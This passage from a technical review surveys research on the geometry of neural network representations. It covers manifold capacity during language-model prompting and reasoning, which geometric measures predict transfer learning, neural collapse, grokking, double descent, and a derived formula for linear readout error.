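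Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that in the poor runs the categories were separable but the model's output layer was badly aligned with them. This would explain the low accuracy, but they didn't test it directly by training a separate linear classifier on the same activations. If the output layer is the only problem, that classifier should do well in the poor runs.

The effect of depth on capacity depended on whether the prompt asked for the labels being measured. For example, when demonstrations were for sentiment, adding more of them raised capacity for the other labels in the earlier layers but lowered it in the later ones. Kirsanov and colleagues also trained soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors optimised for a task and used in place of written text. These left the early layers almost unchanged and reduced the capacity of irrelevant labels near the output more than demonstrations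 did. The speech networks had shown the same kind of trade-off between words and speakers, but training determined it in those networks, whereas here changing the prompt produced it without changing the model's weights.

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) suggests one way a prompt could raise capacity. In three language models and three vision-language models, prompts moved the geometry towards the structure of the requested task, at depths that varied with the model and the task. Shifts and rotations explained some of the effect, but only affine maps, which can also stretch and mix directions, nearly reproduced the new geometry. Such a map can raise capacity without changing separability in the full layer, so a prompt might make a task's categories easier to use without making any new categories separable. The study did not measure capacity, so this is untested.

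### Capacity during step-by-step reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, capacity changes from token to token as well as from layer to layer. Chun and colleagues tracked these changes in Ministral 3 8B Reasoning as it evaluated nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". The main task had 256 expressions, each with 31 operations that the model worked through in a fixed order. It answered 99.2% correctly when it wrote out the steps and 59% when it had to answer at once.

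For each operation, Chun and colleagues split the 256 activations at a given layer and moment by whether the result was true or false. They then calculated capacity as 2, the number of classes, divided by the critical dimension for this one dichotomy. If the points had no structure, the critical dimension would be about 128 by Cover's theorem, and the capacity about 0.016.

At layer 20, capacity for an operation's result rose sharply just before the model wrote that result, then fell back close to the random baseline. It rose again, but less, when a later operation required the result. The first rise began in layers 13 to 15 and had spread to all layers just before the model wrote the answer. Afterwards, capacity stayed elevated for a while in the early layers but fell quickly in the middle layers, and the result was no longer easy to separate in layers 16 to 32. Whether capacity rises with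 depth therefore depends on when it is measured, even for the same model, task and labels.

Chun and colleagues also found the second rise when they made the model write asterisks in place of the intermediate values, so the rise was not just preparation for writing the earlier result again. They found similar rises and falls in Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b, and in a task that required determining whether an applicant described in a short paragraph met a set of criteria.

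Linear probe accuracy changed much less than capacity. In the later layers, probes could still identify an operation's result with more than 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations, although capacity had already fallen sharply. Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model retains the information, and high capacity as a sign that it is ready for use. On this view, the model makes a result easy to separate only while that result is needed, which leaves room for other results.

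They suggest that the model stores a result by rotating it out of the directions it uses for computation. Rotating the whole representation leaves capacity unchanged, so it can't explain the fall in capacity. Either the difference between true and false must have shrunk relative to the other variation, or some points must have crossed to the wrong side. The second explanation is consistent with the probe results, because a probe with 90% accuracy still misclassifies one point in ten, whereas capacity requires a hyperplane that classifies every point correctly. Recomputing capacity without the points that the probe misclassifies would help distinguish the two explanations.

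## Which measures predict how a network will generalise?

A network generalises if it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. These can be new images of the classes it learned, or images of new classes, which test whether its representation transfers to another task. Among image classifiers with similar accuracy, the dimension of the object manifolds predicts transfer better than accuracy does. The classifiers that transfer better tend to have higher-dimensional manifolds, even though higher dimension makes manifolds harder to separate if all else is equal.

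SueYeon Chung, who helped originate manifold capacity theory, co-authored all four studies that test or derive these measures most directly, so results from other groups are important. Most of the evidence covers only the last layer before the output.

### Measuring how much a network has learned

In lazy training, a network's hidden layers barely change, and it mainly learns how to read out the features it started with. In rich training, the hidden layers develop features suited to the task. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou and colleagues controlled how rich training was by multiplying the network's output by a factor. When the factor is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the labels, so training is lazy.

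They then tested how well capacity and four other measures reflected this known setting:

- Accuracy.
- Weight change, which is the size of the change in the weights divided by their initial size.
- Representation–label alignment, which is the CKA between the representation and the labels.
- NTK–label alignment, which is the CKA between the labels and the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK is a table that gives, for each pair of inputs, how much a small training step on one changes the output for the other.

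In two-layer networks that learned to classify random clouds of points, capacity distinguished the settings more clearly than the other measures. Chou and colleagues then kept the factor fixed and varied the dimension of the input clouds, so that some networks started with better features than others. Capacity reflected this difference, but representation–label alignment ranked the networks in the wrong order.

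Weight change is zero before training by definition, so it can't detect capacity that a network already has at the start. This matters for the recurrent networks that Chou and colleagues trained on simulated decision tasks. Networks whose initial weight matrices had low rank gained more capacity during training, which agrees with earlier work that measured weight change. But all the networks finished with about the same capacity, because those with high-rank matrices started with more. The low-rank networks still ended with a larger manifold radius and a smaller manifold dimension than the high-rank ones.

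Chou and colleagues also proved that, in a two-layer network with a fixed random readout, a larger first step of gradient descent gives a higher capacity, and that accuracy on new data after this step increases with capacity. The proof applies in the limit of many units, inputs and input dimensions. It covers only the first step because its approximation may fail after that.

Richer training does not always produce more useful features. When Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the ten training classes kept rising as training became richer. Linear probe accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 rose at first, then dropped sharply in the richest networks. The capacity of the CIFAR-100 classes dropped too, but measuring it requires images of those classes, so it can't be used to predict the result before they are available.

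### Forecasting transfer from the original classes

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou and colleagues tested whether measurements on the original classes alone could forecast transfer. They trained networks from five architecture families on CIFAR-10, using two optimisers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. The researchers then trained linear probes for new classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet on the last layer before the output, and correlated the probes' accuracy with each measure:

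| Measure on the original classes | How well it predicted transfer |
|---|---|
| Test accuracy | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Sparsity and other simple activation statistics | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Confidence and entropy of the outputs | Less well or less consistently than the geometric measures |
| Neural collapse, the tightness of classes relative to the distance between them | Less well or less consistently than the geometric measures |
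| Numerical rank | Well in most settings, with exceptions such as VGG-19 trained with one of the optimisers |
| Participation ratio of each class | Well in all architectures |
| Effective dimension and utility from GLUE | Well in all architectures |

Networks with a higher effective dimension and utility transferred better. The participation ratio was also a strong predictor, so this experiment doesn't show that anchor points are needed to predict transfer well. Numerical rank, which decreases across the tunnel layers of an overly deep network, was less reliable for comparing different networks.

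A higher manifold dimension does not always predict better generalisation. For corrupted images of the original classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks have a very high manifold dimension but generalise poorly, so a higher dimension suggests better generalisation only among trained networks of similar accuracy.

### Choosing between pretrained networks

Chou and colleagues then applied the rule to 20 architectures from the PyTorch library. Each comes with two sets of weights, v1 and v2, and v2 is always more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers predicted that the weights with the higher effective dimension and utility would do better when they trained linear probes on nine other data sets. Three of the pairs show how the results varied:

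| Network | Weights | Effective dimension | Utility | ImageNet accuracy | Probe accuracy, aircraft | Probe accuracy, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y 1.6GF | v1 | 11.06 | 0.933 | 78.0% | 42.8% | 53.9% |
| RegNet Y 1.6GF | v2 | 8.60 | 0.909 | 80.9% | 25.9% | 40.6% |
| WideResNet-50 | v1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
| WideResNet-50 | v2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6% | 28.0% | 47.5% |
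| ViT-H/14 | v1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7% | 46.9% | 85.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | v2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6% | 55.2% | 88.9% |

For the 14 pairs in the published results where the rule gave a clear prediction, it was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in about a third of these 126 comparisons, and in 37% of comparisons across all 20 pairs.

Always choosing the v1 weights would have been nearly as accurate as the geometric rule, since they did better in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The geometric rule was right 81% of the time for the eight RegNet architectures, but only 63% of the time for the other six. For the two largest vision transformers, it was right in one of nine comparisons for ViT-H/14 and four of nine for ViT-L/16. The controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 is therefore stronger evidence for the rule than the pretrained networks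 are.

### Why tighter classes can transfer worse

In capacity theory, a lower manifold dimension makes classes easier to separate. But a network lowers it by removing variation within each class, and a new task may depend on that variation. For example, a network that only has to recognise aeroplanes can ignore the differences between models of aeroplane, which leaves little information for a later probe to tell them apart. Low utility, which indicates excessive compression, is a sign of the same problem.

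Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension and utility as overspecialisation, in which a network relies on a few features that happen to work on its training data, such as grass in photographs of cows. This is plausible, but they didn't identify the features or change the geometry directly to see whether transfer improved.

An earlier study from another group, *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020), supports the trade-off. Among networks trained with different loss functions, those that separated classes more had higher ImageNet accuracy, but their features were less useful for other tasks. The choice of loss function changed only the last few layers, as measured by CKA, so earlier layers may not show the same trade-off.

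### Neural collapse

The extreme case of tight classes is neural collapse, which often appears late in the training of a classifier. It has four parts:

1. The representations of all training inputs in a class converge to the class mean.
2. The class means become equally distant from their common centre and spread as far apart as possible. With k classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them, seen from that centre, is −1/(k − 1). For ten classes, the angle is about 96°.
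3. The readout's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The readout therefore assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested whether generalisation depends on collapse. They used the measure

$$\mathrm{NCC}=\sum_{c\ne c'}\frac{V_c+V_{c'}}{2\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2},$$

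where μ_c is the mean of class c and V_c is the spread of its points around that mean. A low value indicates collapse. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra reward for a high NCC, the classes spread out, but accuracy on both training and validation images stayed the same.

This makes sense geometrically because a class can spread parallel to a separating hyperplane without crossing it. The experiment shows that a network can recognise familiar classes accurately without collapse, but it didn't test transfer to new classes.

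*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports transfer results. It compares a network's encoder with the projector on top of it, in two designs called "fixed" and "plastic". The first numerical column measures variation within classes, so a lower value means more collapse. The last column is an average over eight data sets.

| Design | Part | Variation within classes | Error on original classes | Error on new classes |
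|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Projector | 0.088 | 13.6% | 84.4% |
| Fixed | Encoder | 3.794 | 16.4% | 57.4% |
| Plastic | Projector | 0.393 | 12.6% | 66.4% |
| Plastic | Encoder | 2.175 | 15.5% | 41.9% |

Within each design, the less collapsed part did worse on the original classes but much better on new ones. Of the two encoders, however, the less collapsed one transferred worse. The degree of collapse may therefore predict transfer better across the parts of one network than across different networks, which would explain its modest performance in the comparison by Chou and colleagues. Collapse also helps with detecting inputs from unfamiliar classes. In the fixed design, the projector's error on this task was 69.5%, compared with 90.6% for the encoder.

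Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the dimension of all classes together, using the participation ratio of the final representation in 52 ImageNet classifiers. Adjusted for the number of parameters, this ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10. These correlations don't show that accurate networks have high-dimensional classes, because the participation ratio of all the data can rise while the dimension of each class falls, as happened in the speech networks.

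It also does not contradict Ansuini and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks have a lower intrinsic dimension, because the two measures can move in opposite directions.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network reaches almost perfect training accuracy while its test accuracy stays near chance, then generalises much later. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) attributes the later generalisation to task structure that emerges in the network's input embeddings. Another explanation is that training switches from a lazy regime, in which the network's features barely change, to a rich regime of feature learning. On a strict version of this account, the representation should hardly improve until test accuracy starts to rise.

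In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues tested this by tracking the last representation separately from the readout. They trained fully connected networks and transformers on three kinds of task: adding two numbers modulo 113, combining two reorderings of five items, and finding the parity of three hidden bits among 40. Each of their measures reveals something that another can miss:

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
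|---|---|---|
| The network's own accuracy | How well the representation and readout work together | Which of the two limits performance |
| Linear probe accuracy | How well a newly trained readout works on the representation | Geometric changes that leave accuracy the same |
| Critical dimension | How few dimensions the classes need to stay separable | Whether the network's readout uses that separability |
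| NTK–label alignment, training minus test | Whether updates to the readout favour the training inputs | Whether the classes are separable |

In most cases, the critical dimension began to fall well before test accuracy rose. Depending on the task and architecture, about 20–80% of its total fall on training data came before that rise, and about 5–50% of its total fall on test data. The 5% figure is close to what the strict lazy-to-rich account predicts, so the evidence against that account is stronger for some tasks than for others.

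The difference in NTK–label alignment was typically largest after the network had fitted the training data but before it generalised, and was much smaller in comparable networks that didn't grok. Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves slowly throughout training, while the readout quickly adapts to the training inputs.

An independent study of grokking in image classification, *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues, 2024), found a more abrupt change. Manifold capacity rose rapidly at the same time as test accuracy, and this jump was absent when generalisation wasn't delayed. The NTK, however, moved away from its initial state well before test accuracy rose, which also counts against the strict lazy-to-rich account.

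The two results may differ partly because capacity is inversely proportional to the critical dimension. If the critical dimension falls from 480 to 120 in three equal steps, two-thirds of the rise in capacity comes in the last step, so a steady fall in critical dimension can look like a late jump in capacity. The studies also used different tasks, so this may not be the whole explanation.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) supports the view that learning is gradual. In networks trained with a bias towards the task's true structure, representations of test inputs from the same class became more alike, relative to those from different classes, thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. Networks trained with a shuffled version of this bias showed almost no such structure until late in training.

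### Changing dimension to speed up grokking

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, changed the geometry of the hidden layers directly by penalising variance outside each layer's leading directions. He also chose how many directions to leave unpenalised. On modular addition, the network took about 362,000 steps to generalise without the penalty and about 7,000 with the best penalty settings.

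Leaving 16 to 64 directions free gave fast generalisation, but compressing further, to eight or fewer, made it slower and less predictable. Starting the penalty very early also slowed learning, and too strong a penalty could prevent generalisation. Removing too much variation similarly harmed transfer.

A fall in dimension didn't determine when the ordinary network generalised. The participation ratio in its deepest hidden layer halved after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the network generalised only after 250,000 to 500,000. The penalty also reduces the total variance of the activations, so the lower dimension may not be the only reason the penalised network learned faster.

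### Misleading recipes and double descent

The measures can also show when delayed generalisation results from an unusual training setup. *Two Speeds of Learning* re-examines a published example of grokking on MNIST digits, in which the network was trained on only 1,000 images and its initial weights were more than four times their usual size. Before test accuracy rose, probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so the representation was getting worse. The network's readout also overfitted the training images much more than the probe did. With standard training, the delay and these warning signs disappeared.

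Chou and colleagues found a similar problem in epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again during training while training loss falls steadily. Researchers usually produce this effect by giving some training images wrong labels. In the example that Chou and colleagues studied, the measures changed as follows:

| Stage | Linear probe accuracy | Critical dimension | NTK–label alignment |
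|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy falls | Levels off | Rises | Falls |
| Test accuracy recovers | Stays above the network's accuracy | – | Becomes higher for the wrongly labelled images than for the correctly labelled ones |

While probe accuracy stayed level, only the critical dimension showed that the classes were becoming harder to separate in few dimensions. The probe was also more accurate than the network on correct labels, so the representation contained information that the network's readout did not use. During the recovery, the wrong labels increasingly determined how the readout changed, even though test accuracy was improving. Training without wrong labels removed both the double descent and these signs.

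### A formula for the error of a new readout

The studies so far measure geometry and then check whether it correlates with generalisation. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) instead derives the error of a linear readout from the geometry. It assumes that a few latent variables, such as an object's size, position and angle, generate the inputs. Each task divides the space of these variables with a random hyperplane, for example by separating chairs on the left from chairs on the right.

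The readout learns from p labelled examples. Its weights are the average of the activation vectors, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, so for balanced classes they point from one class mean to the other. On new inputs, its average error over all tasks is

$$E=\frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2p\,c^2\,\mathrm{PR}}+\frac1f+\frac1s-1}.$$

PR is the participation ratio of all the activations together. To define the other three terms, Wakhloo and colleagues write Ψ for the covariance matrix of the units, Ω for that of the latent variables and Φ for the covariances between the two:

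$$\begin{aligned}
c&=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Phi\Phi^{\top})}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Psi)\operatorname{Tr}(\Omega)},\\
f&=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Phi\Phi^{\top})^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Omega)\operatorname{Tr}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\,\Omega^{-1}\Phi^{\top}\Phi)},\\
s&=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Phi\Phi^{\top})^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Omega)\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Phi^{\top}(\Psi-\Phi\,\Omega^{-1}\Phi^{\top})\Phi\bigr)}.
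\end{aligned}$$

The correlation c measures how strongly the units respond to the latent variables. The factorisation term f is highest when independent latent variables have perpendicular directions with equal variance. The term s is high when unrelated variation avoids those directions. Increasing c, f, s or PR lowers the error if the other three stay the same. With many examples, the remaining error depends only on f and s.

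Suppose a layer contains an exact copy of ten independent latent variables with equal variance. Then f is 1 and 1/s is 0, and the formula gives an error of 29% with 10 examples, 12% with 100 and 4% with 1,000. Now suppose a layer encodes two such variables but stretches one tenfold. A hyperplane can still separate the classes in every task perfectly, but f falls to 0.51, which keeps this simple readout's average error near 25% however many examples it gets.

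The theory also covers intermediate layers. In a fully connected network that Wakhloo and colleagues trained on many such tasks, each ReLU raised PR and lowered c, while each set of weighted sums lowered PR and raised c. The error changed little between these steps, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of these changes. In a ResNet-50 trained to locate 12 points on a mouse's body, the formula's predictions were slightly biased but explained 98.8% of the variance in the measured error. The simple readout's errors also correlated strongly with those of a linear support vector classifier, which is not the readout used in the derivation.

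The best geometry depends on the number of examples. If the latent variables are uncorrelated with variances ω_i, the best representation gives each its own perpendicular direction, with a variance proportional to

$$\frac{\omega_i}{2p\,\omega_i+\pi\sum_k\omega_k}.$$

If two latent variables have variances of 10 and 1, the first should get 6.7 times as much variance as the second with one example, but only 1.2 times as much with 100. In this model, low-variance variables are less informative about the average task, so it is best to compress them when there are few examples and expand them when there are many.

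Recordings from eight rats learning to navigate a maze partly fit this prediction. Over the first four sessions, the total dimension of their neural activity fell, while the dimension of the activity related to position and velocity rose. After performance levelled off, the total dimension rose and the correlation c fell, as the theory predicts for a representation that is already near optimal.
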